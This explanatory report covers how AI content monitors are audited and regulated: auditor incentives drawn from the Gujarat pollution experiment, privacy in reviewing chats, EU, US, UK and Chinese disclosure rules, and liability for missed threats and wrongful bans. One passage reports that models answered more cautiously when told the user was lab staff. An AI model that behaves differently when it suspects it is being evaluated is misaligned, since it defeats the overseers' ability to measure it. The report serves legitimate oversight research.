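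**Paid auditors** can have much of an insider's access while keeping some distance from the company. They can bring specialists whom a regulator couldn't afford to employ permanently. But the company chooses and pays them, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. The experiment in Gujarat tested what happens when companies no longer choose or pay their auditors.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

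Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors. An auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the regulator. An audit team could take at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. A firm that filed false reports could lose its licence.

Even so, auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, which is less than proper measurements would cost at most plants. Some auditors were evidently reporting some readings they had not taken.

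Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They randomly assigned about half the plants to the new system, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, compared with an average of about 24,000 that other plants reported paying.
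- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also arranged back-checks at some plants that had kept the old system, so they could compare the two.

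| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | about 29% | about 5% |
| Soot and dust readings that auditors placed just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings that back-checks placed just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, while back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The new system cut false reports by about 80%, although the 39% figure shows that some auditors were still making up favorable numbers.

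Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, which gave them different incentives. Better firms joining the experiment therefore can't explain the improvement.

Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations at the plants under the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

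The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. These plants probably responded more to honest reporting because they faced harsher penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was just above the limit.

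Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They have some evidence for linking pay to accuracy. Reported pollution fell through the first year, then jumped at the start of the second, when the bonuses began. But no control group had every change except the bonuses, so this evidence is weaker than the main result. They also warn that the benefits might fade after two years, for example if the people doing back-checks began to collude with auditors.

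### What would carry over to AI monitors

Central payment would carry over most easily. AI companies could pay into a shared fund, which would set auditors' fees high enough to cover the work. In the earlier example, a reasonable estimate of misses requires labelling 95,000 unflagged conversations, which takes about 7,900 hours at five minutes each. An auditor who charges for 500 hours and reports the same precision is probably doing what the cheap auditors in Gujarat did.

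Random assignment is harder, because there are few large AI companies and few people qualified to audit them. An auditor may also need months to learn how a company's monitors work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is expensive. The fund could assign an auditor for three years and bar the company from ending the arrangement early.

For back-checks, a separate body would relabel a random fifth of the conversations in each audit. Two honest people can disagree about whether the thriller writer broke a rule, so a single mismatch is weaker evidence of a false report than a mismatched chimney reading would be. The direction of the disagreements is more informative. If an auditor and a back-checker disagree on 60 conversations and the auditor's label favours the company in 55 of them, the difficulty of the cases probably isn't the only explanation.

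The problem may also be visible in the auditors' reports. If a contract requires 90% recall and every auditor finds between 90% and 92%, someone should reopen the samples. An AI audit has one advantage over a factory visit, whose date the plant knew in advance, because auditors can sample conversations from any past week. A company therefore can't improve the result by adjusting a threshold for the day of the audit. This works only if the company keeps complete logs that it can't alter.

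### Who audits the auditors?

Financial auditing has dealt with this question for longer. Duflo and colleagues describe a 2002 US law that put the auditors of public companies under the supervision of a private non-profit corporation. The corporation decides who may carry out audits, investigates auditors and sets fines, but the law did not change who hires the auditors. A proposal to make companies change auditors regularly failed, despite support from three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator.

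The credit rating industry suggests why it matters who hires the checker. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

A body that supervises AI auditors should reopen some past audits at random and others because they look risky. It should publish the two sets of results separately, because a high failure rate among the risky audits is a poor guide to the rest. If the body finds a bad audit, it should find out whether the auditor lacked skill, lacked access or changed an unwelcome result, since each problem needs a different response.

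Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI auditors don't yet have an agreed standard. The article is about audits of AI models, but much of it applies to content monitors. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, these evaluators would see about as much as its internal risk staff and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

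Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. But he also warned that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called this arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

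As a compromise, some auditors could interview staff and work on the company's systems, while colleagues who never visit the company choose the samples and sign the report. Someone outside both the company and the auditing organisation could read the redacted passages and state publicly whether the redactions hid an unfavourable finding.

The tested system may also behave differently for an auditor. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found that models' answers changed depending on who the models were told they were talking to. The answers tended to be more cautious when the user was described as AI lab staff, although the effects were small on average. Content monitors built on language models may also respond differently to different users, which is one more reason to test them through ordinary-looking accounts.

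Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't help people anticipate new problems. Both are right about content monitors, because random samples measure how many violations a monitor currently misses, while planted cases test the monitor against violations that users haven't tried yet.

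Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. For a content monitor, that would include people who train classifiers, a statistician, specialists in violence and child abuse, and speakers of the languages under test. Few firms could put such a team together for every client.

Monitors can also change quickly. Anthropic changed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 at least three times between June and August 2026, so an annual audit could describe a monitor that no longer exists. An auditor could keep up more easily by measuring a small sample every week and investigating in depth only after a major change or an odd result.

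### Combining the overseers

No candidate combines independence, access, skill and power, but a company can divide the work among several. Its internal team would measure the monitor every day and label the 3,000 conversations. An auditor chosen and paid through the shared fund would relabel 600 of them, interview staff and plant test cases. The regulator, or another body where no regulator has the authority, would relabel 120 without warning and could order the company to fix any problems it found.

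Outside researchers would test the public product without asking the others. A standing board would hear individual disputes, especially those that raise a question about the rule, and could require the company to answer. If the auditor reported excellent results while researchers kept finding obvious misses in Turkish, the regulator would know to focus its next back-check on Turkish.

This arrangement still depends on people who could all be wrong or dishonest at once. But more of them would have to agree to hide a failure, and several would work from evidence that the company doesn't control. The arrangement also limits how many people need to read users' conversations, since only some of the checks require the text.

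### What overseers need to read

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full. The contractors rate the chatbot's replies to help OpenAI improve its models, and Cox doesn't describe them as checking content monitors. But an overseer who labels real conversations would see similar material. A person who worked with the prompts told Cox that users probably had no idea a contractor might be analysing their chats.

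The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through. OpenAI also says its privacy filter can miss unusual identifiers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that contractors can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates where the person may live.

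Removing more information would protect users better but could make the labels less accurate. The thriller writer's conversation is worrying partly because the office building is real. If a filter replaces its name with "[address]", a reviewer can't tell whether the building is real. A better filter would write "[real office building]" and keep the name in a separate file, which a reviewer could open only after recording a reason.

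An overseer can also answer many questions without reading private chats.

| Question | What the overseer needs to see |
| --- | --- |
| How quickly did the company act on flags? | Times and decisions, without any text |
| Does the monitor catch known kinds of violation? | Planted cases, which contain no user's words |
| How many flags were wrong? | A sample of flagged conversations |
| How many violations did the monitor miss? | A sample of unflagged conversations |
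| Was one user's ban or referral justified? | That user's relevant conversations |

Measuring misses intrudes the most, because nearly everyone in the sample has done nothing wrong. In the earlier example, a reasonable estimate required reading 95,000 of about 1,000,000 conversations. The number needed depends on how rare misses are, so a service with the same error rates and a billion conversations would still need only 95,000, or roughly one conversation in 10,000.

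Reading only the chats of users who agree would be less intrusive. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models, and Constantin reports that this review covers users who have turned on a setting. But a sample of only these users would be a poor measure of misses, because someone planning an attack has an obvious reason to leave the setting off.

Companies should at least tell users that auditors may read their conversations. Constantin cites *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling in which the EU's highest court held that a company must inform people before passing on their data. This duty applies even if the recipient can't identify anyone, so removing names before an audit wouldn't remove it. When Cox asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats, the company did not answer before publication but later pointed to a help page.

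Reviewers who read conversations should use a system that prevents them from copying text and records every conversation they open. The overseer should check those records, since oversight has also failed if a reviewer looks up a former partner's chats.

### Checking decisions without reading the conversation

If nobody is allowed to read the traffic, an overseer could use CorrectGuard, a checking model by Faulkner and colleagues. It has versions for two levels of privacy.

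In the less strict version, people can't read the conversation but a model can. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the text, the monitor's decision and ten worked examples from other datasets, and asked whether the decision was correct. This gave the largest improvements, but it still sends the private text through another AI system.

The stricter version also hides the text from the checking model. Software first turns the text into a list of 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. Other researchers have shown that such lists can reveal much of the original wording, so CorrectGuard keeps only whether each number is positive or negative and adds random noise. The checking model receives the resulting list and the monitor's decision.

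Several versions of CorrectGuard score each decision by how likely it is to be correct, so an overseer can rank them. The three monitors tested were wrong on about 33% to 44% of decisions in the pooled data. By accepting only the highest-scoring decisions, an overseer could keep 38% to 52% of the total, depending on the monitor, with an error rate of 15% among those kept. For an error rate of 10%, the overseer could keep only 24% to 36%.

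Using the fingerprints removed much of this benefit. At a 10% error rate, an overseer could accept about 14% of one monitor's decisions and under 2% of those from the other two. For now, strict privacy leaves too little information for the method to be very useful.

Even the better versions can't replace a measured error rate. In the best case, their scores still differed from the actual share of correct decisions by an average of about 21 percentage points, so a company that averaged the scores could badly misjudge its monitor. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend the method more for ranking decisions than for estimating overall accuracy. The method may also help less with ordinary traffic. With the weakest monitor, the two most successful versions that used GPT-5.4 improved results on 11 of 13 datasets, but not on the only one made up entirely of harmless requests.

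A business that lets no outsider read its traffic could have its own staff label conversations chosen using the ranking, along with a random sample, and give the auditor only the counts of correct and incorrect decisions. The auditor would then have to check the staff's labelling, and could do so without seeing any private conversations by adding cases with known answers to the set the staff label.

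## What the law makes companies disclose and have audited

Unless a law prevents it, an AI company can refuse an outside audit, or publish its monitor's precision without disclosing how much the monitor misses. Most AI laws cover what a model can do and how its developer tested it, but few cover the monitor that reads what people type. The law that goes furthest in regulating monitors is European, and legislators wrote it mainly for social media and online marketplaces.

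### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, in full force since February 2024, covers services that carry, store or help people find other people's content. *Chapter III*, from the law firm Hannes Snellman, reproduces the articles relevant to monitors. Article 14 requires a company to describe its moderation tools in its terms and conditions, including automated decisions and human review. Article 15 requires a public report at least once a year that includes "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. Most small companies are exempt from this reporting requirement.

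The act does not define accuracy, and Wei and colleagues warned in 2023 that using the term in its literal sense would mislead readers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, later partly addressed this in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which requires companies to report accuracy, precision and recall in separate rows for each moderation system and describe how they calculated them. Companies have had to collect data for the regulation's reporting templates since 1 July 2025. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU report every six months, and the others once a year.

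The regulation sets no minimum score, and each company chooses which items to test and who labels them. It also calls for all three figures "for automatically removed content". A company that examines only what it removed can calculate precision but not recall, because the content it missed is still online.

The largest services must also assess the risks they pose to society, pay for an independent audit every year, and give data to approved researchers, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

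### What eight platforms disclosed

The first reports on the new templates cover July to December 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked the reports of the eight largest social media platforms in the EU against a public database, where platforms must also file a statement of reasons for each restriction. The filed statement records the grounds and whether software was involved, but not the post itself. The reports and the statements should describe the same decisions, so the researchers compared the reports' totals with all 630.27 million statements that the eight platforms submitted in those six months.

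The platforms reported these figures for their automated moderation:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
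| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Facebook reported 100% accuracy although its systems missed 48% of violations. Both figures can be right after rounding, because nearly all posts are harmless. If Facebook had published only its accuracy, as the act's wording seemed to allow, nobody outside the company would have known about the missed violations.

YouTube's recall on user content means its systems caught about one violation in 670. If all three of its figures describe the same items, about 1.1% of those items were violations, and a filter that removed nothing would also have been 98.9% accurate. YouTube probably catches more than that, since it reported nearly 30 million removals and other actions taken on its own initiative. It more likely calculated recall in an unusual way, but readers would need to see the method to confirm this.

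Snapchat reported 84% accuracy, 94% precision and 95% recall, but these figures cannot all describe the same set of items. If the set contains 100 violations, 95% recall means Snapchat catches 95 and misses 5, and 94% precision means it also raises about 6 false alarms. That makes about 11 errors among at least 106 items, so accuracy would be at least about 90%. Snapchat may have averaged results from several classifiers or countries, which would explain the mismatch but also make the overall figures hard to use.

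TikTok reports 97.6% here as its precision, a figure it has elsewhere described as decisions "confirmed as correct". This clarifies what TikTok means by the figure, but not how it picked the videos or who judged them. TikTok's three figures are consistent with each other only if about 96% of the tested items were violations. That test set is very different from ordinary uploads, so TikTok's accuracy is not comparable with Facebook's.

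The reports were also supposed to break these figures down by language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content. So an overseer who suspects that a platform's monitor misses far more in Slovak than in English could check this at only some of the eight platforms.

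### Where the reports and the database disagree

Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no statements in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation. Trujillo and colleagues find this implausible, since X restricted practically all of that content on the day it was posted.

The totals in the companies' reports also differ from those in the database. YouTube reported 29.95 million actions that it took against user content on its own initiative and under its own rules, but the database holds 0.17 million. Snapchat reported 19.79 million such actions against 0.69 million in the database, and TikTok reported about 90 million more than it had filed there. For actions that followed a user's notice of illegal content, Snapchat instead reported fewer than the database holds, 2,961 against 1,755,538.

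Platforms must file each statement "without undue delay". LinkedIn and Snapchat usually did so on the same day. TikTok took a median of 17.6 days and filed nothing on 36 days. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, and its median delay was 30.9 days. A researcher following moderation during an election campaign could have been a month behind on X.

Trujillo and colleagues rated the quality of each platform's reporting from 1 to 5. X received 1.00 for its database records and 4.67 for its report, which tied with Facebook and Instagram for the best score. The researchers suspect that separate teams at X produce the records and the report. The ratings involve some judgement, and they measure whether the files are complete and consistent, not whether the platform moderates well. When the database and the report give different totals, the study cannot show which is right,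 and a platform could make the same mistake in both without anyone noticing.

Still, the disclosure rules let three researchers find all these problems from public files, without any platform's help, because the law requires similar information in two places and in a form that software can read. They recommend that software validate every report before publication. Checking whether the three error figures are arithmetically possible would take only a few lines of code and would have caught Snapchat's.

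### What the yearly audits found

Auditors have access that researchers lack. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the published audits of 21 very large platforms and two search engines. Nineteen of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion. KPMG is an audit firm, so it has an interest in how useful such audits look.

That result sounds worse than it is, because a few failures can produce a negative overall opinion. On individual duties, 79% of opinions were positive, 15% were positive with comments and 6% were negative, an improvement on the year before. The negative opinions cluster in content moderation:

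- On telling people who report content what the platform decided and how to contest it, 43% of opinions were negative, up from 15%.
- On informing users of the outcome of a complaint, 24% were negative, up from 15%.
- On giving priority to "trusted flaggers", organisations with official status for reporting illegal content, 23% were negative, up from none.

Some auditors also noted that reports left out accuracy and error rates or did not break them down by language. Auditors gave three negative opinions and seven positive opinions with comments on the duty that includes the language breakdown.

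Article 18 of the DSA requires services that host content to tell the authorities promptly when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Auditors found significant delays in escalating such cases, keyword lists too short to detect threats, and slow manual sorting. Most platforms passed despite these problems, as only 5% of opinions on the main duty were negative, down from 15%. Article 18 does not require platforms to count how many of these referrals were mistaken.

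The audits have weaknesses of their own. KPMG found that auditors disclosed their testing methods inconsistently. Auditors gave no overall opinion on Facebook and Instagram because the Commission had so many open investigations. The audits were therefore least useful to the public where regulators had the most doubts. According to KPMG, X received no negative opinion on any single duty, even though an earlier study by Trujillo and colleagues had found serious inconsistencies in its database records. The study and the audits cover largely different months, so this does not prove that the auditor was wrong. But a favourable audit opinion on a reporting duty does not guarantee that the data are reliable.

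Enforcement has been slow. KPMG counts 58 formal requests for information since the DSA took effect, which led to 15 investigations. Three of those investigations had ended by the time KPMG published its count, two with binding commitments and one with a fine.

### Does the law cover an ordinary chat?

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* notes that ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in the DSA's strictest tier. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The Commission will supervise it together with Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, because OpenAI's European company is in Ireland.

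In its announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that can respond to prompts and search the web. The search part fits the law's definition of a search engine. OpenAI reported about 159 million monthly EU users of search, far above the threshold, and told Euractiv that its published figures cover only search, according to PYMNTS.

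Whether the new duties extend to the rest of ChatGPT is disputed. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that the designation leaves most conversations uncovered. A request to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the act, while a discussion of whom to vote for may not. The act's recitals support a narrow reading. If a company offers both covered and uncovered services, the rules apply only to the covered ones.

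Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) set out an argument for broader coverage in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. OpenAI must assess the risks of its service and of "related systems", and the chat function arguably counts as one. In its announcement, the Commission also claims the power to investigate "any related system". As a counterargument, they note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its private messages. They expect the Commission's supervision of OpenAI over the coming months to settle the question. A court could also settle it, since Amazon and Zalando have both challenged their designations.

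The act could cover only part of a conversation, as the thriller writer's example shows. When the writer asks about the real office building, ChatGPT may search the web, which brings that exchange within the act. It may then answer a question about the guards' shifts without searching. If a monitor reads the whole conversation, an auditor who could examine only the exchanges where ChatGPT searched would see an arbitrary subset of the monitor's decisions. A sensible audit would test the whole monitor, including its decisions on messages the act doesn't cover.

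OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* weakens the narrow reading a little, because it lists ChatGPT's chat interface as a covered service, separately from ChatGPT Search. OpenAI may have listed it as a precaution, without accepting that the law required it.

The label matters as much as the scope. Had the Commission called ChatGPT a platform, OpenAI would have had more duties concerning individual moderation decisions, such as filing statements of reasons in the public database. Stan explains that the label might also have helped OpenAI avoid liability for what ChatGPT writes. Trujillo and colleagues describe the duty to break down accuracy by language as applying to very large platforms, although KPMG's summary treats it as covering search engines too. Before the designation, Joan Barata, a visiting law professor at Católica University in Porto, doubted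 that ChatGPT fitted any of the law's basic categories. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, he also pointed out that an AI company implements some of its content policies technically and never writes them as rules. An auditor cannot easily check a monitor against an unwritten policy.

From January, OpenAI will have to assess risks, at least for search, every year and before it launches features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Slaughter and May expects this to be harder for AI services, which change faster than older platforms (*ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026). If OpenAI names its classifiers as a way to reduce those risks, the yearly auditor will have grounds to ask how well they work. So will approved researchers, who can request data to judge whether a company's countermeasures are adequate. Researchers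 elsewhere have struggled to get such data, as Trujillo and colleagues note, so the right to request it may take years to produce results.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have filed

OpenAI and Anthropic already report under the DSA's general rules, and each published a short overview alongside its data files. Neither overview states an error rate. OpenAI's covers all of 2025 and has two sentences on automated moderation, which state that people supplement the software and that safeguards reduce mistakes. Anthropic's covers May to December 2025 and only the parts of Claude.ai that the company considers subject to the act. Anthropic adds that the reporting templates are "not always suitable" for a service like Claude.

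The figures belong in the spreadsheets, which OpenAI calls the authoritative disclosure. For each classifier, a reader should look for accuracy, precision and recall, and a description of the method. Without that description, the numbers could be as hard to interpret as Snapchat's or YouTube's.

According to its cover letter, OpenAI counts warnings to users as "suspension" of the service, so the number of suspensions in the spreadsheet overstates how many people lost access. It also sorts users' reports by the category the user picked, even when reviewers later found a different violation or none. The count under "violence" is therefore the number of reports users filed in that category, including any that reviewers did not confirm.

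### The AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act mainly regulates the model itself. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them with deliberate attacks, and reduce any "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

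Companies can show that they comply with the law by following the voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. The code lists filtering a model's inputs and outputs among the possible safeguards, and signatories commit to testing whether their safeguards work and whether people can get around them. The code covers systems like OpenAI's two-tier monitor for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

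The code addresses harm on a very large scale, so it mostly doesn't cover a monitor that looks for threats against one person. The tests also focus on whether dangerous requests get through. Anthropic's original block on nearly all biology questions would have done well on such a test, even though it stopped many harmless questions. Companies give the details to the Commission and have to publish only summaries, so outsiders may never see any figures.

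### American commitments and state laws

The newest federal measure in the United States is voluntary. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The commitments carry out September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Minimum standards for internal controls, which the auditors would presumably check, are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline. A content monitor could reasonably count as an internal control, depending on how the standards define the term.

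State laws are binding but narrow. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to judge whether their countermeasures work. The act covers a monitor only if the company relies on it to reduce such a risk, and it doesn't require companies to commission an outside audit or report the monitor's error rate. The state's attorney general enforces it. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

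Laws on companion chatbots come closer to regulating everyday monitoring. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting when users express suicidal thoughts and referring them to crisis services. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has required a similar protocol since January 2026, and operators must publish details of it. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

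Detecting suicidal thoughts is a monitoring task, so these laws regulate monitors, at least on services that meet their definitions of a companion. But a count of crisis referrals, like OpenAI's count of reports to the police, doesn't show how many cases the monitor missed or how many of its alarms were false. Neither law requires the labelled sample of conversations needed to measure those errors.

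### A complaint right in Britain and pass marks in China

Britain's Online Safety Act gives users a right to complain about a service's use of automated detection, which the act calls "proactive technology". The act covers search services and services on which users share content with one another, and the media regulator Ofcom enforces it. OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* (2026) tells British users that they can complain if the company has used such technology to moderate content in a way that breaks OpenAI's own terms. The page lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and other automated systems as proactive technology.

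The right to complain covers only breaches of the company's own terms. If OpenAI's terms allow it to scan for threats, a classifier that wrongly flags a thriller as a real threat hasn't broken them, and the writer would have to use the ordinary appeal instead. Vague terms therefore leave users little to complain about. OpenAI aims to review complaints within ten business days, but it will contact the user only if it needs more information or has something to add, so someone whose complaint exposed a real fault might never find out.

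Unlike Europe, China includes pass marks in its standards. A national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It builds on TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024 that set out the numerical tests. Under that document, a provider keeps a bank of at least 500 questions that its service should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The tester draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The service must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and at most 5% of the second.

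In the terms used for monitors, that is a recall of at least 95% and a false-positive rate of at most 5%. Requiring both is sensible, but the limit on false alarms is loose. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 conversations, a service at these limits would wrongly refuse about 50,000 and correctly refuse 950. The sample is also so small that a service that really refuses 93% of the questions it should refuse would pass about one time in ten.

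The test measures the whole service, so an overseer would learn little about the monitor on its own. Providers also write their own question banks, which lets them tune the service to the test. The service must refuse some political speech that other countries protect, so a higher score can mean more censorship. The two numerical limits are the useful part of the Chinese approach. A regulator elsewhere could apply them to a narrower list of harms and test the service with secret questions that the company did not write.

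### Duties, dates and gaps

| Regime and enforcer | What it requires about the monitor | From | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Digital Services Act, general duties; national regulators, and the Commission for the largest services | Describe moderation tools; publish accuracy, precision and recall | February 2024; templates since July 2025 | No minimum score, and the company chooses the test items |
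| EU Digital Services Act, very large services; Commission with national regulators | Yearly risk assessment and audit; data for approved researchers | January 2027 for ChatGPT | Ordinary chats may fall outside |
| EU AI Act and code of practice; Commission | Test safeguards against large-scale risks | August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Little attention to false alarms or everyday threats |
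| White House accord; voluntary | Outside auditors; standards for internal controls | 31 December 2026; 31 January 2027 | The standards may not cover content monitors |
| California frontier AI act; attorney general | Publish how the company assesses countermeasures to catastrophic risks | January 2026 | No compulsory audit or error rate |
| California companion chatbot law; private lawsuits | Publish a suicide protocol; report the number of crisis referrals | January 2026; yearly reports from July 2027 | Misses and false alarms go uncounted |
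| New York companion law; attorney general | Have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts | November 2025 | No test of whether detection works |
| UK Online Safety Act; Ofcom | Let users complain about automated moderation that breaks the company's terms | March 2025 | Errors that the terms allow don't count |
| China's generative AI standard; Cyberspace Administration | Test refusals against numerical limits | November 2025 | Mixes model and monitor; includes political censorship |

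## Who answers for a wrong judgement

If a company bans the thriller writer by mistake, the writer may want to know what happened, get the account back or recover the money lost on a missed deadline. The company needs records to explain the decision, and staff with the power to reopen an account or withdraw a report to repair it. If the mistake was a missed threat, the harm may be impossible to repair. Legal liability means having to pay damages, usually for breaking a duty of care to the injured person and so causing harm. A company can owe an explanation and a repair without being liable, because even a careful reviewer applying a sensible rule will ban a few novelists.

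### Mapping a missed threat and a wrongful ban

The best-documented wrongful ban comes from photo storage, and Kashmir Hill reported it in The New York Times in 2022, in *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor*. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his son's swollen groin, and a nurse asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied the photos to Google, whose classifier flagged them. A Google reviewer confirmed the flag, and the company closed his account and reported him. He lost his email, contacts and phone number. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google refused to restore the account after he sent it the police report.

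The table sets his case beside OpenAI's decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge user in June 2025.

| Who | Missed threat: Tumbler Ridge | Wrongful ban: the father |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrote the rule | OpenAI required a credible and imminent risk | Google had to decide how to treat medical photos |
| Built the monitor | The monitor flagged the first account; another system missed the second | The classifier flagged an innocent photo |
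| Set the threshold | The threshold for a flag worked; the one for a referral is in dispute | Google treated the photos as enough to close the whole account |
| Reviewed the case | Reviewers found a violation but no imminent planning; plaintiffs say managers overruled them | A reviewer confirmed the flag, and Google rejected the appeal |
| Deployed the service | OpenAI | Google, which also supplied his email and phone service |
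| Audited the monitor | No auditor publicly known | No auditor publicly known |

An overseer can find out who has the most to explain by asking, for each decision, whether a different one would have changed the outcome. A better classifier would not have changed OpenAI's decision in June 2025, because the monitor had already flagged the account. OpenAI has said that a looser referral standard would have changed it, so whoever wrote the standard has to explain it. If a manager overruled the reviewers, that manager also has to explain why. In the father's case, the last decision is the hardest to defend, because by then Google had evidence that its first reviewer lacked.

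One company filled nearly every role in both cases. When a business builds a service on another company's model, the roles are split between the two companies. Anthropic's planned service for confidential businesses sends flags straight to the customer, so if the customer's staff ignore one for a week, Anthropic may be unable to explain why. The contract should specify who reads flags, who may contact the police and who answers a user's appeal.

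### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

Seven families sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in April 2026, and 30 people who had been at the school filed complaints on 2 September. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, describes two main claims: that OpenAI wrongly failed to notify the police, and that it aided and abetted the shooting.

The second claim is probably harder to prove. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a case about an Islamic State attack, the US Supreme Court held that aiding and abetting requires conscious, culpable participation, and that failing to remove terrorists' content was not enough. The plaintiffs can reply that ChatGPT wrote answers to the attacker, whereas Twitter only carried other people's posts.

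The September complaints also allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP. The complaints say the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. One complaint makes this allegation "on information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for something they think is true but can't yet prove. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part, and said the investigators and lawyers report to Kwon. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon doesn't say whether the investigators recommended a referral.

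British Columbia announced its own suit on 21 September. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that the province accuses OpenAI of negligence and says the company's claims about ChatGPT's safety were inadequate in practice. Any proceeds would go to the town, partly towards a new school. The province argues in its filing that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." To win damages, it will have to show that a call probably would have prevented the attack, which is difficult because the attack came eight months after the ban.

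OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, replied that OpenAI had made its decision in the United States.

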